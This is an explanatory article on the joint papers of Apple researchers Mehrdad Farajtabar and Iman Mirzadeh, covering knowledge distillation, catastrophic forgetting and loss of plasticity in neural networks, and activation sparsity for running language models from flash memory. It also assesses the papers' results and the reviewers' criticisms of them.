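# Mehrdad Farajtabar and Iman Mirzadeh: joint research from continual learning to reasoning in language models

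## Who the two researchers are and what they have published together

Mehrdad Farajtabar and Iman Mirzadeh are machine-learning researchers at Apple. They have published together since 2019, at first mostly on how neural networks forget what they have learned, and later on how large language models compute and reason. The general press covered some of the later papers. Mirzadeh's *Publications* page links to WIRED and the Los Angeles Times for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a test of arithmetic reasoning. It also links to Forbes and Mashable for *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a test of reasoning on problems of graded complexity, and to the Financial Times for *LLM in a flash* (2023), a method for running language models with little memory. The two papers on reasoning are a small part of the joint work, most of which concerns forgetting, memory and how efficiently models run and train.

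### The ideas behind the papers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape in which each weight is one horizontal direction, training moves downhill and ends near a minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. Some minima are narrow, so a short step away raises the loss a lot, and others are wide. Curvature is how steeply the loss rises around a minimum, and researchers measure it by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

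A network usually trains on all its data in shuffled order. In continual learning, it trains on a sequence of tasks or data, usually without full access to the earlier data. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on cars and trucks. The second round of training changes the weights that the first task depends on, and nothing in the new loss prevents this. Accuracy on cats and dogs can then drop sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

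A large language model (LLM) is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, matters most here because *GSM-Symbolic* builds on it. A benchmark score is hard to interpret if the test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, because the model may be recalling answers that it appears to work out.

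### Two careers

Farajtabar studied social networks before neural networks. Farajtabar's doctoral thesis, finished at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2018, was on point processes, which are probability models of when events happen. Papers from those years apply them to the spread of fake news and to online user activity. The Org's professional profile *Mehrdad Farajtabar* lists a job as a research scientist at Google DeepMind from September 2018 to August 2022, followed by a move to Apple that same August. Farajtabar's job at Apple is research scientist and team lead. Farajtabar was still there in the summer of 2026. Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026* (2026) gives the institutions of outside collaborators but gives none for Farajtabar, who co-authored three papers at the conference.

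Mirzadeh began a year's work at a company called Sokhan AI in August 2017 and finished a first degree at the University of Tehran in March 2018. Mirzadeh started a doctorate at Washington State University in August 2018, a month before Farajtabar started at DeepMind. Mirzadeh's homepage names Hassan Ghasemzadeh as supervisor and continual learning as the subject. In a CV from late 2025, Mirzadeh lists an internship at DeepMind hosted by Farajtabar from August to December 2021, the completion of the doctorate in August 2022, and a research post at Apple from May 2023 onwards. Apple still calls Mirzadeh an Apple researcher in a 2026 account of its 2025 workshop on reasoning. Mirzadeh gave a talk there on reasoning and language models, and Apple thanks both Mirzadeh and Farajtabar for their part in the event.

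The internship did not start the collaboration. By August 2021 the two had already written four papers together, from different institutions.

### The first joint paper

They posted the earliest of these, *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, in February 2019, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2020. Its subject is how to make a network small enough for a phone or a sensor. Knowledge distillation does this by training a small network, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Given a picture of a truck, the teacher may assign a probability of 0.9 to "truck", 0.08 to "car" and 0.02 to "ship". This is more informative than the bare label "truck", because it also shows which wrong answers are nearly right. The student's loss then has two parts:

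(1 − λ) × (error against the true labels) + λ × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the teacher counts.

The paper's main finding is that a better teacher makes a better student only up to a point. When the researchers kept the student fixed and made the teacher larger, the student at first improved and then got worse. They offered two reasons. A small network lacks the capacity to imitate a function as complex as a very large network's. A large teacher also assigns higher probability to its top answer, so its probabilities move towards 1 and 0 and lose the extra information that made them useful.

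Their solution is a network of intermediate size, the teacher assistant, which learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. This makes the difference in size smaller at each step. In experiments on standard image datasets, students trained this way were slightly more accurate than those trained directly from the large teacher. Mirzadeh's master's thesis of December 2020, *Improved Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, takes its title from the same work.

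### Seventeen papers

As of February 2026, Mehrdad Farajtabar's page on dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, listed seventeen papers co-written with Iman Mirzadeh. They take up thirty entries because many appear twice, as a preprint and in a conference volume. The older entries give Mirzadeh's name as Seyed-Iman Mirzadeh. Mirzadeh is not a co-author of any of Farajtabar's three papers at the ICML conference of July 2026, but the two may have published together elsewhere since February.

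Dates in the table are the months of the preprints, and author positions follow the conference version where there is one. ENLSP is a workshop on efficient language and speech processing. Another bibliography, ML Anthology's *Farajtabar, Mehrdad*, is the source for listing *The Illusion of Thinking* at NeurIPS and *SALSA* at a NeurIPS workshop, where it appeared under a different title.

| Preprint | Paper | Venue | Subject | Mirzadeh | Farajtabar | Authors |
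|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant | AAAI 2020 | Making networks smaller | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Apr 2020 | Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism | CVPR workshop 2020 | Forgetting and dropout, the random switching-off of units | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Jun 2020 | Understanding the Role of Training Regimes | NeurIPS 2020 | Forgetting and training settings | 1 | 2 | 4 |
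| Oct 2020 | Linear Mode Connectivity | ICLR 2021 | Forgetting and the paths between minima | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Oct 2021 | Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically | ICML 2022 | Forgetting and network width | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Feb 2022 | Architecture Matters in Continual Learning | Preprint | Forgetting and network design | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Feb 2022 | Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model | CoLLAs 2023 | Forgetting in groups of networks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
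| Oct 2023 | ReLU Strikes Back | ICLR 2024 | Skipping needless computation in LLMs | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Dec 2023 | LLM in a flash | ACL 2024 | Running LLMs with little memory | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Sep 2024 | Scaling Smart | ENLSP 2024 | Starting a large LLM from a small one | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Oct 2024 | GSM-Symbolic | ICLR 2025 | Reasoning in arithmetic | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Oct 2024 | Duo-LLM | ENLSP 2024 | Varying computation by token | 2 | 9 | 9 |
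| Oct 2024 | Computational Bottlenecks | ENLSP 2024 | Cost of training small LLMs | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Nov 2024 | SALSA | NeurIPS workshop 2024 | Averaging weights when training on human feedback | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Apr 2025 | TiC-LM | ACL 2025 | Continual learning in LLMs | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Jun 2025 | The Illusion of Thinking | NeurIPS 2025 | Reasoning and problem complexity | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Oct 2025 | Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World | Preprint | Why networks lose the ability to learn | 4 | 7 | 8 |

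The papers fall into two periods. Farajtabar and Mirzadeh released no new joint preprint between February 2022 and October 2023, when *ReLU Strikes Back* came out. Their 2023 conference paper is a later version of a preprint from before this gap. During the gap, Farajtabar moved to Apple in August 2022, the month Mirzadeh finished a doctorate, and Mirzadeh followed in May 2023.

The first period has one paper on distillation, followed by six on continual learning. The ten papers in the second period are more varied. Five deal with the efficiency of running or training language models, two with reasoning, and one, *SALSA*, with training on human feedback. The other two, *TiC-LM* and *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, return to continual learning. ML Anthology lists a first workshop version of *TiC-LM* from 2024. The pair still publish on continual learning alongside reasoning, and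 it remains the largest single topic in the table, with eight of the seventeen papers.

Each also publishes a good deal without the other. Mirzadeh, but not Farajtabar, helped create OpenELM, a family of small language models that Apple released in 2024. Mirzadeh coauthored three of the eleven preprints that dblp lists for Farajtabar in 2025. In 2024, the count was five of six, all posted between September and November.

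### What the order of authors can show

By custom, the first name on a machine learning paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work, and the last to the senior researcher who supervised it. The first four papers list Mirzadeh first, Farajtabar second and Ghasemzadeh last, which suggests a doctoral student working with the student's own professor. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, which appeared in October 2021 in the middle of the DeepMind internship, lists Farajtabar last and does not include Ghasemzadeh. The simplest explanation is that Farajtabar supervised the work as the internship's host.

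Farajtabar has been last author on nine of the thirteen papers since then, Fartash Faghri on three and Keivan Alizadeh on one. Mirzadeh was first author on all of the first six papers but on only two of the next eleven, *ReLU Strikes Back* and *GSM-Symbolic*. Parshin Shojaee is listed first on *The Illusion of Thinking*, but Mirzadeh's CV puts an asterisk beside both their names, which customarily indicates equal contribution. Shojaee did that work as an intern at Apple, and Mirzadeh had earlier been an intern at DeepMind.

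Farajtabar and Mirzadeh's co-authors changed almost completely between the two periods, so any ideas carried over from the early work came mainly through the two of them. Razvan Pascanu of DeepMind co-wrote four of the papers on forgetting, from June 2020 to February 2022, and none of the later ones. Alizadeh co-wrote nine of the ten papers from the Apple years. dblp also lists a 2017 paper on recommendation systems that Alizadeh and Farajtabar co-wrote before Farajtabar and Mirzadeh had published together. Samy Bengio co-wrote *TiC-LM* and both papers on reasoning. Only Dong Yin wrote with the pair in both periods, on two of the papers on forgetting and later on *SALSA*.

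Author order does not show who had an idea, designed an experiment or wrote the text, and a middle position among eight or eleven authors indicates almost nothing. The last author may have supervised the work weekly or done little more than head the team. Dates are sometimes better evidence. Farajtabar published a method against forgetting, *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, in October 2019, without Mirzadeh and six months before their first joint paper on the subject. This is consistent with Farajtabar having brought continual learning to the collaboration but does not prove it, since the two were already working together by then and Mirzadeh may have been reading the same literature.

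### The move to language models

The dates suggest that they made this move together. Farajtabar's new papers in the first year at Apple were about training models for images. *ReLU Strikes Back* is the first paper on large language models in Farajtabar's full publication list, and also the earliest one among the selected publications on Mirzadeh's CV.

The reason for the change is harder to establish. Mirzadeh gives none in the CV or on the homepage, which lists the efficiency and reasoning ability of language models as current interests and still includes continual learning. The CV also lists an interview from before the change, on continual learning for the AutoML Podcast in May 2022, and one from after it, on intelligence and reasoning in current models for Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2024. The two researchers may have followed the field's turn to language models after the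 release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing would fit, since *ReLU Strikes Back* came out less than a year later.

Mirzadeh had worked on language before the first paper with Farajtabar. Mirzadeh's bachelor's thesis at Tehran was a question-answering system built with deep learning, and Mirzadeh also spent a year at Sokhan AI working on software for understanding natural language.

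## Theory and small-network experiments on forgetting

The early papers relate forgetting to the shape of the loss. How much a network forgets should depend on how far the next task moves its weights from the previous task's minimum and how steeply the previous task's loss rises along the way. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a formula in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* and used it to choose ordinary training settings that reduce forgetting.

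### The bound on forgetting

Take a network that learns two tasks in turn. Call its weights w₁ after the first task and w₂ after the second, and let L₁ be the loss on the first task. Forgetting is the rise in that loss:

F = L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁)

Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated F with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. Write Δw for the change in the weights, w₂ − w₁, and let g and H be the slope and the Hessian of L₁ at w₁. Then

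L₁(w₂) ≈ L₁(w₁) + gᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

If training on the first task ended at a minimum, the slope there is zero and the middle term disappears. The last term is then the forgetting. It is largest when the weights move in the direction of greatest curvature, which gives an upper limit:

F ≈ ½ ΔwᵀHΔw ≤ ½ λmax ‖Δw‖²

Here λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and ‖Δw‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. If λmax is 10 and the distance is 0.5, the bound is ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25. Halving λmax halves the bound to 0.625, while halving the distance quarters it to about 0.31.

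The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss is quadratic all the way from w₁ to w₂. The second assumption is more doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far, but they argue that networks with far more weights than necessary tend to have a smooth, almost convex loss around their minima.

Even when the loss is exactly quadratic, the bound may be far above the actual forgetting. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and zero in all the others, a move of 0.5 perpendicular to the steep direction causes no forgetting, yet the bound is still 1.25. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this is the normal case for a neural network. The paper makes this point too, and says that λmax is useful only if training also lowers the other eigenvalues.

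They then drew on earlier research linking wide minima to good performance on new data to find settings that would reduce the curvature, the distance or both. One is dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. It penalises solutions in which small internal changes have large effects, and it keeps the weights small, so the solutions to successive tasks should lie closer together. Another is the learning rate, the size of each training step. A high rate at the start makes it hard for the network to settle in a narrow minimum, and lowering the rate after every task limits how far later tasks can move the weights. Small batches, the groups of examples used to compute each step, also tend to lead to wider minima.

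### A two-by-two test

To separate curvature from distance, the researchers trained small networks on two tasks from Permuted MNIST, which turns MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a sequence of tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image, with one fixed shuffle per task. They trained each task with either the recommended settings ("stable") or large batches and no dropout or learning-rate decay ("plastic"). The last column below shows the formula's result for their average measurements.

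| First task | Second task | Forgetting | λmax | Distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.19 | 73.1 | 5,850 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.21 | 174.4 | 33,600 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.72 | 74.7 | 21,500 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.73 | 178.4 | 123,000 |

The design worked well. The settings for the first task determined the curvature almost entirely, those for the second determined the distance, and forgetting rose with both. But the bound fails badly as a prediction of how much a network forgets. The paper gives no unit for the forgetting figures, but no plausible unit would bring 1.61 close to 5,850. The bound also puts the two middle rows in the wrong order. It predicts more forgetting from the longer move than from the sharper minimum, but in the experiment the sharper minimum caused more than twice as much. The test therefore supports the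 general idea that wide minima protect old tasks, but gives much less support to the specific formula.

### Stable SGD and its reviewers

The researchers called the recipe "Stable SGD", after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training in small steps on batches of examples. They tested it on sequences of 20 tasks, with a single pass through each task's data. Besides Permuted MNIST, they used Rotated MNIST, where each task turns the digits by a different angle, and Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into 20 tasks of five classes. After the last task, Stable SGD averaged 80.1% accuracy across all 20 tasks on Permuted MNIST, 70.8% on Rotated MNIST and 59.9% on Split CIFAR-100. Naive training (SGD without the recipe) reached 44.4%, 46.3% and 40.4%.

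Stable SGD also beat three methods designed to prevent forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Experience replay stores a few old examples and mixes them into later training, and A-GEM uses stored examples to correct the direction of each training step. The NeurIPS referees trusted this comparison least. In the published reviews of *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), two of the four suspected that the rival methods were doing worse than they should. One pointed out that EWC is just SGD with an added penalty, so plain SGD should hardly be able to beat it.

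Mirzadeh and colleagues partly address this in the paper's appendix, where they gave the competing methods the stable settings too. On Rotated MNIST, EWC rose from 48.5% to 61.4%, A-GEM from 55.3% to 71.1% and replay from 69.2% to 78.2%. The settings therefore help other methods, and replay with them is better than Stable SGD. But EWC with the same settings still finished nine points below Stable SGD. EWC becomes SGD when its penalty is set close to zero, so a properly tuned version should have at least matched Stable SGD. The reviewer's suspicion looks right, at least for EWC.

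Another reviewer ran the released code and got 27.9% on Permuted MNIST, where the paper reports 80.1%. After the authors supplied the correct settings, the reviewer reproduced two of the experiments and raised the score, but warned that the results depended heavily on tuning. The same reviewer questioned the single pass through Split CIFAR-100, since other papers make between 30 and 250. A fourth reviewer wanted harder benchmarks than small images and doubted that the bound would be useful in high dimensions. These criticisms weaken the claim that simple settings beat purpose-built methods, though the large gap between stable and naive training still stands. One reviewer advised the authors to check the comparisons with purpose-built methods or drop them.

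### Straight paths between solutions

Four months later, in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, the same group (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) compared the weights a network reaches by learning tasks one at a time with those it reaches by learning them together. They trained a network on one task, then made two copies of it. They trained one copy on the second task alone, which gives the sequential solution, and the other on both tasks at once, which gives the multitask solution. Because the copies share a starting point, differences between them come from the data, not from random initialization.

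They then measured the loss at points along the straight line between pairs of solutions. On the line from the first-task solution to the multitask solution, the loss on the first task stayed low throughout. On the line from the sequential solution to the multitask solution, the loss on the second task stayed low. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity. The line from the first-task solution to the sequential solution did not have it, and the first task's loss rose along the way. (The midpoint of such a line is simply the average of two sets of weights, and the pair later averaged weights in *SALSA*.)

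The experiment also qualifies the earlier paper, because distance between weights did not track forgetting. After five tasks, the sequential solution had forgotten even though it was closer to the first-task solution than the multitask solution was. Direction explains part of this. On Rotated MNIST, the researchers computed the 50 steepest directions around the first-task minimum and found that the sequential solution lay along them, while the multitask solution lay almost at right angles to all of them. When they trained for 20 passes instead of five, however, both solutions lay in directions that were flat at the minimum, and the sequential network still forgot. The loss must have steepened further out, where the quadratic approximation no longer holds, so low curvature at the minimum is not enough to protect a task.

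They used the straight paths to build a training method, Mode Connectivity SGD (MC-SGD). When a new task arrives, the network first trains on it in the usual way. The method then searches for another set of weights, connected by low-loss straight lines to both the previous combined solution and the new task's solution. It adds up the loss at a few points on each line, and five points were enough. Because the old data are no longer available, the method estimates the loss on earlier tasks from one stored example per class per task.

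| Average accuracy after 20 tasks (%) | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive SGD | 44.4 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| EWC | 70.7 | 48.5 | 42.7 |
| A-GEM | 65.7 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| Experience replay | 72.4 | 69.2 | 46.9 |
| Stable SGD | 80.1 | 70.8 | 59.9 |
| MC-SGD | 85.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 |
| All tasks together | 89.5 | 89.8 | 68.8 |

MC-SGD comes within about eight points of joint training on every benchmark. Its lead over replay is smaller than it appears in the table, because MC-SGD trains on each new task with the stable settings and the table's replay method does not. On Rotated MNIST, replay reached 78.2% with stable settings, which reduces MC-SGD's lead from 13 points to four.

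The straight paths also depend on the networks' starting weights and require the tasks to have something in common. When the multitask network started from different random weights, the paths disappeared on Split CIFAR-100 but remained on MNIST. In a sequence that went from digits to pictures of clothing, the solutions moved farther apart as the researchers added noise to the clothing images or scrambled their labels.

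Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), an independent group, tested the idea on replay in *Rehearsal revealed*. They found that networks trained with replay stayed in the low-loss region of the first task even after five tasks, as linear mode connectivity would suggest, but ended up at the edge of that region. The networks had memorised the stored examples, so their loss was near zero on those examples and much higher on other images from the same task. MC-SGD works with an even smaller memory and could have the same weakness, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the loss along its paths was nearly flat on validation images, which the network had not trained on.

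### Dropout, width and architecture

Before their work on curvature, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar explained the benefit of dropout differently. In *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020) counted how often each unit was active on each task. With dropout, many units were active on some tasks and inactive on others, as if the network used a separate path for each task, and the paths for the first task changed little during later training. After five Permuted MNIST tasks, accuracy on the first was 88.2% with dropout, against 60.6% with plain SGD. The dropout network also had a decaying learning rate and the plain one did not, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to dropout.

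The next two papers varied the network instead of the training settings. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues widened a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer, and forgetting of the first Rotated MNIST task fell from 62% to 48%. Adding layers did not help. In the wider networks, the weights moved less and the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular, so learning the new task did less harm to the old one.

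Other groups have had mixed results with width. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, had already varied the width of three kinds of image network and found that it made very little difference to forgetting. They trained for 30 passes per task, until the networks fitted the training data perfectly, while the Rotated MNIST networks were trained for only five. This may explain the different findings. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training to high accuracy increased forgetting, and that the weights of even very wide networks kept moving a long way. This movement is evidence against the explanation that wide networks forget less because their weights barely move, at least for networks of practical size.

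Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, compared whole network designs. On Split CIFAR-100, a simple convolutional network scored 68.1% with ordinary training, against 45.0% for ResNet-18, a popular design with about five times as many weights. They repeated the comparison on the much larger ImageNet, which partly answers the complaint about small benchmarks. The simple networks still forgot less, but the better ResNets learned each new task so well that the final scores were close.

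If the design of the network matters this much, a ranking of methods on one design may not hold on another, or even on the same design when a different number of layers is trained. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied how many of a ResNet-18's blocks of layers they trained, from only the last to all eight, and froze the rest. They ranked five standard methods each time and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across datasets. A value of 0.49 means that about a quarter of the ten pairs of methods changed order. They did not retune the methods for each depth, which may account for some of the changes. Still, the table above comes from networks in which every layer was trained, and its order may not hold for a model with most of its layers frozen.

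### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains on one task after another can also lose the ability to learn new ones, even while it remembers the old ones. Researchers call this problem "loss of plasticity". Earlier work had listed its symptoms, such as units that never activate. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, tried to explain why further training does not reverse them.

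They answer that training can enter a region of weight settings that it cannot leave. They define such a trap as a surface in weight space to which the gradient of the loss is tangent at every point. Since training moves along the gradient, it stays on the surface once it gets there. They prove that two kinds of trap exist whatever the data, so switching to a new task does not let training escape them.

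One kind is the frozen unit. If a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and its input has become negative for every example, small changes to its incoming weights do not affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and they stay fixed. The other kind is the cloned unit, which has the same output as another unit on every input and receives the same error signal. The gradient for a weight is the product of the output at one end and the error signal at the other, so clones get identical updates and remain clones. Random batches do not separate them, because both are trained on the same batch. A layer of 100 units in 50 cloned pairs can therefore do no more than a layer of 50 units.

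To test this, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network, built a larger one from copies of its units, and continued training. The larger network behaved like the small one under both SGD and Adam, a more elaborate training method. Adding noise to the gradient made the copies diverge, and in simple networks a single step with noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start this. Dropout also made them diverge, because it switches off one copy of a unit but not another, so the two receive different updates. In vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the copies began to diverge after a small disturbance but did not get far.

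The paper also describes a conflict between learning one task well and staying able to learn others. Networks that perform well on new data tend to compress what they learn into a few shared features, which pushes units towards becoming copies of each other. This complicates the 2020 advice from Mirzadeh and colleagues to use dropout. One of their reasons was that dropout creates redundant features, leaving more flat directions in which learning new tasks does not harm old ones. In the 2025 theory, redundancy traps the network, although dropout can also help it escape.

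The proofs establish that a network in one of these traps cannot leave by ordinary training. They do not establish that real networks lose plasticity by falling into these traps, and neither do the cloning experiments, which put the network in one by construction. Some earlier evidence points to other causes. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested inactive units, loss of feature variety and large weights as causes, with largely negative results, and places more emphasis on the shape of the loss landscape. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that none of the existing explanations, including inactive units, held in every setting tested. Frozen and cloned units may well contribute in some networks, but they are unlikely to be the only cause.

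## Measurements of language models' computation, memory and training

When a unit in a network outputs zero, a computer can skip the work that depends on it. A unit that outputs zero for most inputs allows this often and is still useful to the network, unlike a frozen unit, which outputs zero for every example. Farajtabar and Mirzadeh's first two papers on language models measure how much computation, memory and time skipping this work can save.

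### Zeros that save work

An LLM is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The first matrix turns the block's input into thousands of numbers, one for each unit. An activation function then changes each number separately, and the second matrix combines the results. Without the activation function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. ReLU, the simplest common choice, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many newer models use smoother functions, such as SiLU and GELU, which move negative numbers closer to zero without making them exactly zero. For example, SiLU turns −2 into about −0.24.

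Suppose a block has four units, and the first matrix gives them the values 3, −1, 0.5 and −2. ReLU changes these to 3, 0, 0.5 and 0. Each unit has its own row in the second matrix, and the block's output is the sum of the rows, each multiplied by its unit's value. If the rows are (1, 2), (4, −1), (2, 0) and (−3, 5), the output is

3 × (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (4, 6)

The second and fourth rows contribute nothing, so the computer doesn't have to fetch them from memory or multiply them. Skipping the fetch saves more time, because a model that writes one token at a time spends most of its time moving weights to the processor. Activation sparsity is 50% here, which halves the work for the second matrix. With SiLU, the four values would be about 2.86, −0.27, 0.31 and −0.24, so the computer would need every row.

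Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, tested whether models perform worse with ReLU than with other activation functions. Mirzadeh lists the paper as an oral presentation at ICLR 2024. The researchers treated the functions as one family, x·σ(βx), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, 1.7 gives roughly GELU, and larger values approach ReLU. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, once for each of four values of β. Accuracy hardly differed on the three benchmarks they tracked, but sparsity rose steadily with β. They acknowledge that SiLU and GELU were sometimes slightly ahead, and that ReLU would need slightly longer training to catch up.

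Few developers would retrain a large model from scratch for this, so the researchers also converted existing models, which they call "relufication". In stage 1, they replaced the activation function in each feed-forward block with ReLU and trained the model on another 30 billion tokens. This saves work only in the block's second matrix, which accounts for about 30% of the computation. In stage 2, they added ReLUs earlier in each layer, so that the inputs to the attention matrices and the first feed-forward matrix contained zeros, and trained on 50 billion tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on nine benchmarks. OPT already used ReLU and needed only stage 2.

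| Model | Version | Zeros entering the second matrix | Billion operations per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B | Stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B | Stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B | Original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B | Stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B | Stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | Original | 97% | 4.5 | 59.8% |
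| OPT 6.7B | Stage 2 | 97% | 2.8 | 58.6% |

Falcon's computation fell to a third of its original level and its average accuracy fell by two points, but the losses varied by task. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, all three models lost about five points. Falcon also lost seven points on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, but none on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the extra training may be partly responsible, since it was only 3–5% as long as Llama's original training. To separate this effect from that of ReLU, they gave the same models the same extra training with different activation functions and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Falcon scored 27.9% with ReLU and 27.7% with GELU. Guessing would score 25%, so these results provide little evidence about whether ReLU harmed performance.

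A better argument for conversion is that using a smaller model instead gives worse results. The converted OPT 6.7B scored more than two points above the estimated score of an ordinary OPT model that uses the same computation per token.

These savings are counts of operations. To argue that fewer operations would take less time, the researchers relied on another group's calculations for OPT on one type of Nvidia processor. They also found that a model tends to reuse the same units from one token to the next, which matters for memory. About half of OPT 6.7B's units stayed off throughout the first 150 tokens of a text. If each token had switched on a random 3% of the units, only about 1% (0.97^150) would have stayed off that long.

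### Running a model from flash storage

A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than the working memory of most phones. Flash storage, where a phone keeps its apps and photos, is at least ten times larger but much slower to read. In *LLM in a flash*, Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023) kept the whole model in flash and copied weights into memory only when the model was likely to need them.

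Sparsity makes this possible, since the weights of a unit that outputs zero aren't needed. But the system has to identify these units before loading their weights. *ReLU Strikes Back* identified them by multiplying by the first matrix, which would now require reading that whole matrix from flash. Alizadeh and colleagues instead trained a small predictor for each layer to estimate from the attention output which units would be active. For OPT 6.7B, the predictors selected about three times as many units as necessary and missed about 5% of the active ones. The missed units had values close to zero, and accuracy on three benchmarks changed by at most half a point.

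Two other techniques also reduced the reading time. "Windowing" keeps in memory the weights of units that were active for the last few tokens, which works because models reuse units from one token to the next. "Bundling" stores each unit's weights from both matrices side by side, so the computer can fetch them in one larger read, which is faster on flash. The table shows how much each step contributed for OPT 6.7B on an Apple laptop with enough memory for half the model.

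| Method | Read from flash per token | Reading speed | Reading time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything each time | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Add predictors | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Add windowing | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Add bundling | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

The researchers report that OPT, at twice the size of the available memory, ran 4–5 times faster on an ordinary processor (CPU) and 20–25 times faster on a graphics processor (GPU) than with naive loading. The GPU gains more because it computes a token in about 22 milliseconds, so naive loading had taken up nearly all of the running time. Other models gained less on the CPU, where Llama 2 ran about three times faster and the smaller Phi-2 just over twice as fast.

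Naive loading is also easy to beat, because it reads the entire model for every token and makes no use of the available memory. Keeping half the model in memory is a fairer baseline for measuring what sparsity adds. The full method was still 2.8 times faster than this baseline for Falcon and 1.9 times faster for Llama 2 on the CPU.

With this method, the sparse model drew less power than a similar dense one (a model that uses all its weights for every token), but it took longer and so used more energy in total. The paper gives no figures for this. Energy use remains an obstacle for the approach in general. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), by an unrelated group, cites the energy needed to move data out of flash as a reason to do the computation inside the flash chip.

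### What happened to the idea

Developers did not go back to ReLU. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2025) describe existing activation sparsity methods as either suited to older ReLU models or dependent on extensive further training. Sparsity today more commonly comes from a mixture of experts, which divides each feed-forward block into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Mirzadeh and colleagues had already described this design as activation sparsity in groups.

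Mixture-of-experts models can also run with weights kept in flash. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a DeepSeek model with 748.5 billion weights on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Each layer uses 6 of its 384 selectable experts per token, and the weights that must stay in memory take up 7.6 gigabytes. *DeepInfer-Mac* cites *LLM in a flash* among the work that established that sparsity makes flash useful for running models. *Paging the Experts* (2026), which reports a similar experiment on an iPhone, says its measurements do not establish, among other things, how well the model performs tasks or whether it is better than a smaller model that fits in memory.

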